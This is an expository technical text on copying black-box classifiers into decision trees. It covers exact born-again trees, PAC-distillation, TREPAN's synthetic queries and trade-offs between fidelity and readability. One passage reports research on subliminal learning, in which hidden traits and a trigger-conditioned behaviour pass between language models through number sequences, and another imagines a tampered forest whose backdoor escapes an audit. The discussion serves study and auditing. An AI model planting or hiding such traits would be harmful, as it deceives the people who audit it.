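A single decision tree may have to be very large to copy even a simple forest exactly. Suppose a forest has nine trees, each of which checks for a different symptom and votes "ill" if the patient has it, and the majority vote decides the forest's answer. A single tree that always agrees with the forest has to keep checking symptoms until one side has five votes. This can happen in 252 ways, so the tree needs 252 leaves. To copy a forest of 21 such trees, it needs over 700,000.

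A smaller tree can agree with this forest most of the time. If each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients, a tree that follows the majority of three symptoms has 6 leaves and agrees with the forest on 71% of patients. Using five symptoms takes 20 leaves and gives 79% agreement, and using seven takes 70 leaves and gives 86%. Each extra point of fidelity takes more leaves than the one before. Small trees usually do better on real data, where features are correlated and a few matter much more than the rest.

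*Born-again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a tree ensemble for every possible input. The name comes from Breiman and Shang, whose 1996 method fitted a tree to an ensemble's answers on a sample of inputs, so the copy was only approximate.

The exact method works because every question in a forest compares a feature with a threshold. Together, the thresholds divide the space of possible patients into boxes. The forest gives one answer throughout each box, since none of its questions can tell two patients in the same box apart. An exact copy therefore never needs a threshold that the forest doesn't use. For a region $R$ made up of such boxes, the depth of the shallowest exact tree is

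$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the forest gives one answer throughout } R \\ 1 + \min_s \max\{\Phi(R_s^-), \Phi(R_s^+)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is a threshold that cuts $R$ into $R_s^-$ and $R_s^+$. The algorithm starts with the whole space and works down to smaller regions, storing each result because the same region comes up many times. It can also skip many cuts, since a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it.

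Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, whether the goal is the least depth or the fewest leaves, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In their tests, running time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees. It fell as the training set grew, because trees grown from more data used more similar thresholds.

They ran the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten forests for each dataset.

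| Dataset | All ten trees of the forest | Exact tree with the fewest leaves | Exact tree with the least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit risk | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

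A person could read the 12-leaf tree for pulsars, but hardly the 890-leaf tree for breast cancer. These forests are also tiny compared with the 100-tree forests that Grau and colleagues used as black boxes.

Many of the leaves cover inputs that never occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every question that had no training examples on one side, which cut the average from 567 leaves to 33. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training example, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on other inputs. Average accuracy on unseen cases barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but on the breast-cancer data it fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned tree and the forest must disagree on at least 0.7% of cases there. The pruned tree is unreliable for auditing how the forest treats unusual patients, because pruning removed the branches for patients unlike any in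 the training data.

More recent work on exact compression mostly keeps an ensemble instead of producing a single tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method that drops some trees and reweights the others. It searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree, corrects the weights, and repeats this until no such input exists. Two methods from 2026 compress further by guaranteeing identical answers on fewer inputs. One covers only inputs that resemble the data, and the other also requires the original ensemble to be confident. An auditor might accept the first restriction, but the second excludes borderline patients from the guarantee.

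### When a network already computes a tree

A neural network has no list of thresholds to work from, so turning one into a tree needs a different approach. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, set out when such a conversion is possible and how much it costs. He defined PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm receives a black box $f$ and a number of inputs drawn at random from a distribution $D$ that it doesn't know. Whatever $f$ and $D$ are, it must return a student $g$ that satisfies

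$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[g(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \epsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, for example, the student's fidelity has to be at least 95% in at least 99% of runs.

The definition closely follows PAC-learning, a standard definition of what it means to learn from examples. But a learning algorithm has only the labels of the sampled inputs, while a distillation algorithm has the whole black box and can inspect its internal workings. A weaker version, agnostic distillation, covers cases where no student in the chosen class can match the black box. It only requires the student to come within $\epsilon$ of the best one in the class. A 20-leaf copy of the nine-symptom forest could meet at most this weaker standard.

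Boix-Adserà proved that if students in the class can copy the black boxes to any desired accuracy, distillation needs a number of inputs at most proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$, regardless of how many possible black boxes and students there are. The result does not bound computing time. Agnostic distillation can need far more inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

Computing time is a serious obstacle when the student is a decision tree. Even if a network's outputs exactly match those of some small decision tree, finding that tree by querying the network is NP-hard. It is much easier if the network depends on only a handful of its features, because we can then use queries to identify those features quickly and tabulate the network's outputs for every combination of their values.

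Boix-Adserà got around the obstacle by looking inside the network. Each path down a tree corresponds to a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "abnormal electrocardiogram and cholesterol above 200". His method assumes that for every path in the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the network's unit activations, with weights that are not too large, equals 1 when the patient meets all the conditions and 0 otherwise. This assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which a good deal of evidence from trained networks supports.

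The algorithm begins with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of the units can reproduce each one. It extends those that pass by one condition at a time, testing the longer combinations at each step, until it reaches the desired depth. The list stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of such combinations with small weights. The algorithm then assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees best with the network. If all combinations of yes/no features are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it also grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth, which is still practical for a tree shallow enough to read.

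Boix-Adserà tried this on networks he had trained to imitate random trees with 100 yes/no features. For trees five questions deep, the algorithm tested about 540,000 of about 2.5 billion possible combinations. The recovered tree was right on every input for four of the five networks and on 97% of inputs for the fifth. When the algorithm tested only about 8,000 combinations, the recovered trees were right on 69% to 81% of inputs.

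A small tree could represent what these networks compute. A network trained on real diagnoses may not compute anything close to a small tree, and then the method comes with no guarantee. The method is also decompositional, meaning it uses the network's internals, so it can't be used on a black box that only returns labels.

### When the labels leave the copy open

Two trees can give the same answers for all 1,000 of the doctor's patients and different answers for the next one. Labeling more inputs rules out more of the wrong trees, and a short calculation shows how many are enough. If a student disagrees with the black box on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it matches the black box on $m$ random inputs is below $(1-\epsilon)^m$. If there are $|H|$ possible students, the chance that any such bad student matches on all $m$ is at most $|H|(1-\epsilon)^m$. This is no more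 than $\delta$ if

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extended this to students that get up to $k$ of the sampled inputs wrong:

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln\left(\frac{|H|(k+1)\,\epsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}\right) + k\right] + k$$

with $m$ also at least $k/\epsilon$. They chose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which means a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence. By their formula, a tree with 3 questions and no errors needs 124 labeled inputs, and one with 18 questions and up to 15 errors needs 546. Larger trees need more inputs because there are more of them to rule out.

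One step in the published proof wrongly treats 1 as no larger than $\epsilon$, and the formula can give a sample size that is slightly too small. With no errors and 3 questions, it gives 124 inputs, while the simpler argument above gives 132. Exact binomial probabilities confirm that all the sample sizes in the study were still large enough for the number of trees that Ozaki and colleagues assumed. They also assumed that some tree copies the black box perfectly, but the argument works without this if the tree makes no more than $k$ errors on the sample.

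Such a guarantee was hardly necessary in their experiment. The black boxes were language models that filled in a pronoun in a sentence about a person's birth period, location and occupation. The template allows only 360 sentences, fewer than some of the sample sizes, so running a model on all of them would have measured any tree's fidelity exactly.

The calculation is more useful when there are too many possible inputs to list, though its guarantees are weak. Suppose the doctor's tree has 15 questions, chosen from 130 possible ones. There are roughly $3 \times 10^{43}$ such trees. If hers matched the forest on all 900 pseudo-labeled patients, she could be 90% confident of a fidelity of at least 89%. If she instead held back 200 of the patients from training and the tree matched the forest on all 200, she could be 90% confident of a fidelity of nearly 99%.

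Stanton and colleagues tested how much extra labeled data helps. In several of their experiments, the student network had the same structure as its teacher, so it was large enough to copy it perfectly. The students learned only from the teacher's soft labels.

On handwritten digits, the student copied the teacher almost perfectly. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 images, with an accuracy of 84% to 86%. It labeled the full set of 60,000 training images and up to 698,000 images from a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these labeled images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and was about as accurate.

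The results were much worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, where teacher and student were both 56-layer networks. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the dataset with up to 50,000 images produced by a generative network. Agreement on test images rose as the dataset grew but stayed below 80%. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher because it corrected more of the teacher's errors than it added. As it copied the teacher more closely, its accuracy fell and it lost this advantage.

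When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, enlarging the dataset raised the student's fidelity and slightly improved its accuracy. The ensemble was considerably more accurate than a single network, so a student had more to gain from agreeing with it. Even then, the student with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate.

Changing the kind of extra data added little. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, flipping and cropping the training images gave 84.5% agreement, and the best of several more elaborate ways to vary the images gave 86%. Random noise and unrelated images made the students worse on every measure. In another test, the teachers learned from half of the training images. Students trained on the teachers' labels for the other half had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than students trained on the teachers' own half. Using both halves gave the best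 results. This is encouraging for the grey box, whose student also learns from both the black box's training cases and new ones. Yet the best agreement was only about 85%.

Later experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues partly revise this conclusion. When students had only a fraction of the teacher's training data, larger gains in agreement from using the teacher's labels came with larger gains in accuracy. This fits the ensemble result, because a teacher trained on much more data is also considerably more accurate than the student could become alone. Fidelity never reached 100% in these experiments either.

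### When training misses a better copy

Stanton and colleagues found that their students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. With 50,000 artificial images added, agreement on the training data was 95%. With heavily distorted images, it was 60%, although the student had the same structure as the teacher. A shortage of labeled inputs was therefore not the main problem. Larger students did little better, and similar failures appeared with a different network design, a much larger image collection and film reviews.

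Stanton and colleagues examined the problem more closely with a 20-layer network. Agreement on the training data was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A different training algorithm made it worse. Because teacher and student had the same structure, a student with the teacher's exact weights would have agreed with it perfectly. Stanton and colleagues therefore started some students from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. A student whose starting mixture was 25% teacher weights still ended up a poor copy, while one that started at 37.5% reached nearly 100% agreement. Neural networks train in small steps that each reduce the error a little, and when the student started far from the teacher's weights, these steps led to only a decent solution.

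More labeled data therefore narrows down which network is the right copy, but also makes that copy harder to find in training. The heavily distorted images, for example, gave the lowest agreement on the training data but better agreement on test images than several milder distortions did.

An ordinary decision tree is not trained in small steps from a random start, so it can't fail in quite this way. If the tree can grow without limit, it can match every hard label from the black box, because the black box always gives identical patients the same label. Frosst and Hinton's "soft" trees, however, are trained in small steps like a network and could get stuck like one.

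When a tree has to stay small, standard algorithms can still miss a better copy of the black box, because they choose one question at a time and never revise earlier choices. Suppose the black box labels a patient ill when exactly one of two symptoms is present, and each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients. Neither symptom gives any information gain by itself, so the algorithm may start with an irrelevant question, even though a tree with four leaves could copy the black box perfectly.

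Algorithms that search for the best tree of a given size avoid this mistake. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites several studies in which such trees were a few percentage points more accurate on unseen cases than trees built one question at a time. These searches can be slow, but one newer method searches thoroughly only for the upper levels of the tree and finds nearly optimal trees much faster. The cited studies trained on true labels, so the gain in fidelity when training on a black box's labels could be larger or smaller.

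The doctor can find out what is limiting her own tree by comparing how often it agrees with the forest on the patients used to train the tree and on patients she held back. If it agrees on nearly all the training patients but on far fewer of the others, more labeled patients should help. If agreement is low even on the training patients, she can retrain the tree with an algorithm that finds the best tree of that size. If that doesn't help, the tree is too small.

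### What else the student inherits

A faithful student copies more than the black box's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found that, among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity always had the best-calibrated probabilities, even when it wasn't the most accurate. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that image networks trained on a teacher's outputs also developed internal representations similar to the teacher's, although they had no access to its internal workings. Text networks trained this way often resembled the teacher less than networks trained on the true data did.

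The student also keeps the black box's bias. Ozaki and colleagues used this to show what four language models, two versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, had learned about gender and work. These models are trained to fill in missing words. In a typical sentence, the model had to supply the first word of "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The researchers recorded whether it chose "she" or "he", then fitted trees with 3 to 18 questions to the answers.

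Occupation mattered more in these trees than birth period or location. Among the most common rules, half linked "nurse" to "she". Another 46% linked "industrialist", "footballer" or "boxer" to "he", and the remaining 4% linked "fashion designer" or "dancer" to "she". An earlier study that extracted logical rules from the same models by another method found similar biases. The RoBERTa models were harder to copy, with trees of the same size making more training errors.

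The trees here were meant to inherit the bias because they served as surrogates, but the same inheritance would be a fault in the doctor's rules. If her forest tends to miss heart disease in women, her rules probably will too. Leaving out the patient's sex wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since other measurements differ between men and women.

Language models can also pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers then also preferred owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed on only when both models came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that if two networks start from the same weights, training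 one on the other's outputs pulls its weights in the same direction as the other's, whatever the outputs are about.

Later tests disagree on whether the models must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers and found no transfer in either direction between models from the OLMo and Qwen families. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs.

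The effect was usually much weaker between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials in which students learned from a biased teacher's numbers, and counted how often a student preferred the animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of trials when teacher and student came from the same model, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. It happened in 14% of trials when the models came from two different families, with a median rise of 2.5 points. The large number of trials may explain why they detected an effect that a smaller test missed.

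Part of the signal was just how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

More complicated traits can pass between models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on number sequences, but it answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

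None of these experiments used a decision tree as the student, and this kind of transfer to a tree seems very unlikely. A tree has no starting weights to share with the black box and no earlier training on owls or French. It can only output a diagnosis, so a trait that never affects the diagnoses cannot show up in it.

A trait that does affect the diagnoses can pass to a tree, but only if it affects the labels the black box gives to the training inputs. Suppose somebody has tampered with the forest so that it diagnoses as healthy every patient whose cholesterol is recorded as exactly 199.5. If none of the 900 patients has that value, the pseudo-labels will contain no trace of the tampering, and neither will the doctor's rules. That is good for her patients, but an auditor who reads the rules as a description of the forest will miss the tampering.

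## Which inputs should the black box be asked to label?

An auditor who suspects this kind of tampering can make up a patient record with a cholesterol value of exactly 199.5 and run the forest on it. A black box labels any input in the right format, whether or not such a patient exists, so anyone who trains a student on those labels can also choose the inputs.

### Real cases and made-up ones

Real unlabeled cases follow the true distribution, so the few labels requested from the black box go to the kinds of patient the hospital actually gets. Craven recommended using such cases in fields where they are plentiful. Molecular biologists, for example, had far more DNA sequences than they had characterized, and a robot can collect unlabeled cases by saving its sensor readings.

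However, the number of real cases shrinks quickly as a tree branches. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, perhaps 20 are women over 75 with an abnormal electrocardiogram, and the learning algorithm has to use those 20 to choose the next question for that group. A program can instead generate 1,000 made-up records that fit the description and have the forest label them all.

Some of these records may describe impossible patients. The forest was not trained or tested on such patients, but it still labels them because every input ends up in a leaf of every tree. A small student trained on many of them may use up its questions copying the forest's behavior where it doesn't matter.

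Drawing inputs uniformly makes this risk especially high. Craven considered uniform drawing reasonable if the student is meant to copy the black box equally well everywhere. He doubted that a readable tree could do that in most problems, so his algorithm concentrates on inputs that are likely to occur.

### How TREPAN chooses its queries

That algorithm is TREPAN, with which Craven and Shavlik grew decision trees from neural networks. It uses real cases as far as they go and makes up the rest:

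1. Have the network label its own training cases, and use these labels in place of the true ones.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where a split could raise the tree's fidelity the most.
4. If fewer than 1,000 real cases reach that leaf, make up enough to bring the total to 1,000 and have the network label them.
5. Choose a question that separates the classes well, and split the leaf.
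6. Close any new leaf whose cases almost certainly all have the same label.
7. Repeat from step 3 until every leaf is closed or the tree reaches its size limit.

To pick a leaf $N$ in step 3, TREPAN computes

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that end up in the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. Suppose a tree has three open leaves:

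| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

TREPAN splits leaf B rather than leaf C, where the tree copies the network worst, because few patients end up in C. Each leaf's score is the share of all patients who are in that leaf and get different labels from the tree and the network. Subtracting the scores from 100% gives the tree's overall fidelity, 91.6%, and splitting B can add at most 3.6 points. If the hospital has 1,000 records, about 300 of them reach leaf B, and TREPAN makes up another 700.

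A made-up patient has to fit every answer on the path to the leaf. If leaf B is for patients over 60 with a normal electrocardiogram, TREPAN draws an age from the real ages over 60 and sets the electrocardiogram to normal. It draws every other feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. It uses the observed frequencies for a categorical feature, and for a continuous one it in effect picks a real value and adds a little noise.

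TREPAN's questions can be m-of-n tests, which a patient passes by meeting at least $m$ of $n$ conditions, such as "at least two of: over 60, abnormal electrocardiogram, cholesterol above 200". A single 5-of-9 test can represent a majority vote on nine symptoms, for which an ordinary tree needs 252 leaves. To build a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one, as long as the information gain improves. With 1,000 cases and many possible conditions, small gains can easily arise by chance, so the version in Craven's thesis also requires each addition to change the grouping of the cases significantly.

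These tests make it harder to invent patients. TREPAN generates a patient who passes by picking conditions at random, favoring more likely ones, and forcing them to hold until the patient meets enough of them. This produces too many patients who meet more conditions than they need to, although Craven writes that it gives the correct distribution. Suppose a leaf is for patients with at least one of two independent symptoms, one found in a third of patients and the other in half. A quarter of the real patients in that leaf have both symptoms, but 40% of TREPAN's invented patients would. Drawing patients freely and discarding those who fail the test would give the correct share.

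To close a leaf in step 6, TREPAN needs to be confident that at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of the cases there have the same label. In the thesis, this takes

$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

cases without a single exception, where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is 52 cases. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 59, but the difference hardly matters when TREPAN has already collected 1,000 cases at the leaf. A leaf with even one exception stays open, and the tree can keep growing up to its size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

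### The trouble with drawing features separately

Suppose half of the hospital's patients are women and 8% of the women are pregnant. If TREPAN draws sex and pregnancy separately, 4% of its made-up patients will be pregnant, and half of those will be men.

Drawing each feature separately produces more impossible patients when many features are related. If two yes/no features always agree in real patients, and each is "yes" half the time, drawing them separately makes them agree only half the time. With ten such pairs, all ten would agree in fewer than one made-up patient in 1,000.

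TREPAN partly remedies this by switching to feature distributions estimated at a node when the real cases there differ significantly from those higher up. Once the tree has split on sex, for example, the branch for men can have a pregnancy rate of zero. But this helps only after the tree has split on the relevant feature, and the estimates get worse as fewer real cases reach a node.

Craven tested these design choices by removing them one at a time on six classification problems and measuring fidelity on real held-out cases. Removing the node-specific distributions made almost no difference. Replacing the feature distributions with uniform draws lowered fidelity considerably on three problems: heart disease, the stress patterns of English words, and faults on telephone lines.

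Without any made-up cases, the trees got clearly worse on heart disease, word stress and promoters. They did about as well on the congressional voting records and on the protein-coding data, which already had 20,000 real cases. But on telephone faults, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that problem have many known dependencies, and Craven concluded that the made-up cases had misled the algorithm.

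### Making one model out of many

Breiman and Shang's born-again method, the approximate forerunner of Vidal and colleagues' exact one, draws inputs from an estimated distribution, has the ensemble label them, and fits a single tree to the result. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, point out a weakness in its use of rejection sampling, which draws cases from the whole distribution and keeps only those that reach the node in question. If one patient in 500 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 cases there takes about 500,000 draws. In practice, the method produces few new cases for the deep nodes, where they are most needed.

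Domingos (1998) aimed instead to make a readable model more accurate. His method, combined multiple models (CMM), starts with bagging, which trains a rule learner on many random samples of the data and combines the resulting rule sets by vote. The ensemble then labels a large number of made-up examples, and the same rule learner produces one final rule set from these and the original examples.

On 26 datasets, the relearned rule set kept on average 60% of the accuracy that bagging had gained over an ordinary rule set. If the ordinary rule set were wrong on 20% of cases and the ensemble on 15%, keeping 60% of the gain would mean an error of 17%. Domingos reports in *Why Does Bagging Work?* that bagging beat the ordinary rule set on 22 of the 26 datasets, and that the relearned rule set beat it on 18 of those 22. The relearned rule set was typically two to six times as complex as the ordinary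 one. Across different settings, error tended to fall as complexity rose, so a doctor who insists on a very short list should expect less of the gain.

These results suggest that a black box can make a student more accurate even when the hospital has no undiagnosed patients on file. Löfström and Johansson had black boxes relabel the existing cases without adding new ones, and usually saw no improvement. The extra inputs may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different datasets and learning algorithms.

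CMM keeps the original examples with their true labels, while TREPAN replaces those labels with the black box's in its first step. The right choice depends on the purpose. The doctor should keep her 100 diagnoses because she wants rules about heart disease. The auditor wants a tree that describes the forest, and should have the forest relabel those patients too, because any true diagnosis that differs from the forest's prediction would make the tree a less accurate description of the forest.

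How to generate the made-up examples remained unsettled for a long time. Lindgren (2015) still called it an open question for CMM and proposed using the ensemble's structure.

Made-up cases do less damage when they are used only to choose between models trained on real ones. *From Ensemble Methods To Comprehensible Models* grew many overlapping trees from real data, then picked the one that agreed best with their combined vote on a made-up dataset. Each feature value in a made-up case came from a different real case, so this method too assumes that features are independent. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy was 82.4% for the first tree grown, 83.8% for the chosen tree and 85.5% for the combined vote. The chosen tree kept about 45% of the combined vote's gain over the first tree, and all its splits were learned from real cases.

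### Sampling inside each node

Bastani and colleagues tried to avoid both feature values that don't fit together and a shortage of cases deep in the tree. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the real inputs, which treats the patients as coming from several clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster but can be related across the population. For example, if one cluster has a higher average age and a higher average blood pressure than the others, older patients will tend to have higher blood pressure.

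To make up a patient for a given node, the algorithm picks a cluster and then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits the node imposes. If the node requires feature $i$ to lie between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the chance of picking cluster $j$ is proportional to

$$c_j \prod_i P_j(a_i < x_i < b_i)$$

where $c_j$ is the cluster's share of the population and $P_j(a_i < x_i < b_i)$ is the area between the two limits under the cluster's bell curve for feature $i$. The product is the share of the cluster that would reach the node.

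Suppose 70% of patients belong to a cluster with an average age of 45 and 30% to one with an average age of 70, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. At a node for patients over 60, about 7% of the younger cluster and 84% of the older one qualify. Given the sizes of the clusters, the algorithm draws 84% of its made-up patients at that node from the older cluster, with blood pressure and cholesterol typical of that cluster. It never has to discard a draw, so a node reached by one patient in 500 takes no longer to fill than any other.

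The algorithm grows the tree much as TREPAN does, but each split tests a single feature. It always splits the leaf with the largest gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples per node increases, the tree approaches the one the same procedure would grow from unlimited samples. The tree may still have low fidelity, because it may be too small or the fitted clusters may not resemble real patients.

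They compared their trees with CART trees grown from the real training cases alone. The table gives fidelity on held-out real cases as F1 scores.

| Dataset | Cases | Copying a forest: extraction | Copying a forest: CART | Copying a network: extraction | Copying a network: CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | 366 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
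| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Extraction also did better than CART in the other six comparisons. When the black box predicted cars' fuel economy, the extracted trees' average squared error was about 9% lower than CART's. When it predicted students' grades, the error was 38% lower if the black box was a forest and 16% lower if it was a neural network. The remaining two black boxes were control policies. The extracted tree chose the same action as the first policy in 81.3% of cases, compared with 78.6% for CART. For the second policy, the extracted tree's squared error was about a third of CART's.

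Winning all 12 comparisons is good evidence that the method helps, but several of the gains are small. The largest gain is on the dataset with the fewest cases, as expected if the main benefit is making up for scarce data. Extraction also beat born-again trees at every tree size tested, both on predicting diabetes risk and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The born-again method drew from the same fitted clusters in that comparison, so the advantage probably comes from sampling inside the nodes rather than from a better estimate of how the inputs are distributed.

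Another way to keep related features together is to start from whole patient records. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016) adds random noise to the real cases that reached a node and checks that the noisy versions still belong at that node. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) also adds noise to real cases, but only considers thresholds that lie between values found in the real data. It keeps generating cases until the best question is clearly better than the alternatives, so that a second run would probably choose it again.

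Noise can still produce impossible values, as it did in Burger's census records. If only six real patients reach a node, 1,000 made-up ones are variations on those six. They show in detail how the forest treats similar patients, but not what other patients belong in the group.

### When querying beats bulk labeling

The grey box labels its whole pool once, before the student's training begins. TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues query actively, choosing the next inputs to label based on the tree so far.

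Active querying is most useful for locating where the black box's label changes. Suppose the forest labels a certain kind of patient ill once cholesterol passes some threshold between 150 and 300. Labeling 20 similar patients, spread evenly over that range, narrows the threshold to a gap of about 7 points. An auditor could instead take one patient's record, vary only the cholesterol, and halve the range with each query. Seven queries would narrow it to about 1 point, which would take well over 100 similar patients with bulk labeling. The model-copying attacks that Khouna and colleagues tested also search directly for the boundary, using counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that get a different label.

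An auditor may need that precision, since the forest will treat patients on either side of the threshold differently. The doctor has much less use for it, because the forest inferred its threshold from 100 diagnoses and could easily be off by 20 points. Copying the threshold to the nearest point would not make her rules noticeably more accurate.

Bulk labeling is the better choice if real cases are plentiful or hard to imitate. With 10,000 unused records, even a leaf that receives 5% of patients has 500 real ones, and nobody has to model how their features are related. Bulk labeling also suits statistical guarantees like the one Ozaki and colleagues derived. That guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the training sample, so one based on made-up patients would have little bearing on real ones.

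Craven's results on telephone faults show that it is worth trying both real records alone and real records plus made-up ones. The doctor can train one tree on each set, then compare how often each tree agrees with the forest on real patients' records that she kept out of training.

### When the pool is unlike the patients in use

Even a large pool of real cases can produce a less faithful student if they come from a different place or time than the cases the student will be used on. Craven extracted a tree from a neural network that controlled elevators, and the tree's fidelity ranged from 89% to 92% depending on the pattern of traffic in the simulated building. This effect is small, but a hospital's patients can differ more than these traffic patterns did.

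Bastani and colleagues grew decision trees from random forests trained on the records of two healthcare providers and found that the providers recorded high cholesterol differently. At one, 30% of patients had the code for "unspecified hyperlipidemia" and only 2% the code for "mixed hyperlipidemia". At the other, the shares were 18% and 19%. A tree from the first provider that uses only the first code would miss many of the second provider's patients with high cholesterol. Merging the two codes into one feature before training any model is the sensible remedy.

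If the records mean the same thing but the mix of patients differs, the simplest solution is to have the forest label recent patients from the place where the student will be used. These patients don't need diagnoses. If there are too few, the doctor can reweight her old pool. Each patient's weight is their group's share of future patients divided by its share of the pool. Suppose 20% of the 900 patients in the pool are over 75, but half of her future patients will be. Each patient over 75 then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

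Reweighting makes the student depend heavily on 180 older patients. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 900 weighted patients are equivalent to only about 576 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't add a kind of patient that the pool lacks entirely. An auditor could make up such patients, but only if she knows enough about them to make them realistic.

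The forest's labels may also be worse for the new patients. If few of the 100 diagnosed patients were over 75, the forest had little training data for that age group, and reweighting gives its doubtful labels for those patients four times the weight of the others. The auditor still wants the reweighting, because her tree should show how the forest labels the patients it now gets, including its mistakes. But it could make the doctor's rules worse, and she wouldn't find that out by measuring fidelity on the new patients. She would need to have some of the older patients diagnosed, both to test the forest and to train it on that age group.

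## Is the student still readable, and would a second run give the same one?

Pseudo-labels can make the doctor's rules longer because they give the tree learner more patients to train on. The learner stops splitting a group when too few patients remain in it, so a tree grown on 1,000 patients will usually have more leaves than one grown on 100.

### How much longer the rules get

One of the two ways Grau and colleagues measured this is relative growth, the number of rules in the student divided by the number the same learner produces from the labeled cases alone. Each leaf of a tree counts as a rule. If the doctor's tree has 6 leaves when it learns from 100 patients and 18 when it learns from 1,000, its relative growth is 3.

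Simplicity depends only on the final number of rules, $n$. With the settings that Grau and colleagues chose, it is

$$\text{simplicity} = 1 - \frac{1}{\left(1 + e^{-0.1(n - 30)}\right)^2}$$

This gives 0.99 for 10 rules, 0.93 for 20, 0.75 for 30, 0.47 for 40 and 0.09 for 60. The S-shaped curve reflects the idea that a few extra rules hardly matter in a short list, but past some point a person can no longer follow the whole model.

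The table shows the averages over the 55 datasets when 10% of the cases had true labels and a random forest labeled the rest.

| Student | Weighting of pseudo-labels | Relative growth | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | none | 4.24 | 0.57 |
| C4.5 | confidence | 2.74 | 0.67 |
| C4.5 | rough-set | 2.26 | 0.71 |
| PART | none | 3.07 | 0.70 |
| PART | confidence | 2.11 | 0.81 |
| PART | rough-set | 1.99 | 0.82 |
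| RIPPER | none | 3.93 | 0.85 |
| RIPPER | confidence | 2.96 | 0.89 |
| RIPPER | rough-set | 2.42 | 0.91 |

Both weightings shortened every student's rules. With 40% of the cases labeled, C4.5 and PART with rough-set weights produced rules about as long as those learned from the labeled cases alone (a relative growth of about 1), although they had learned from two and a half times as many cases.

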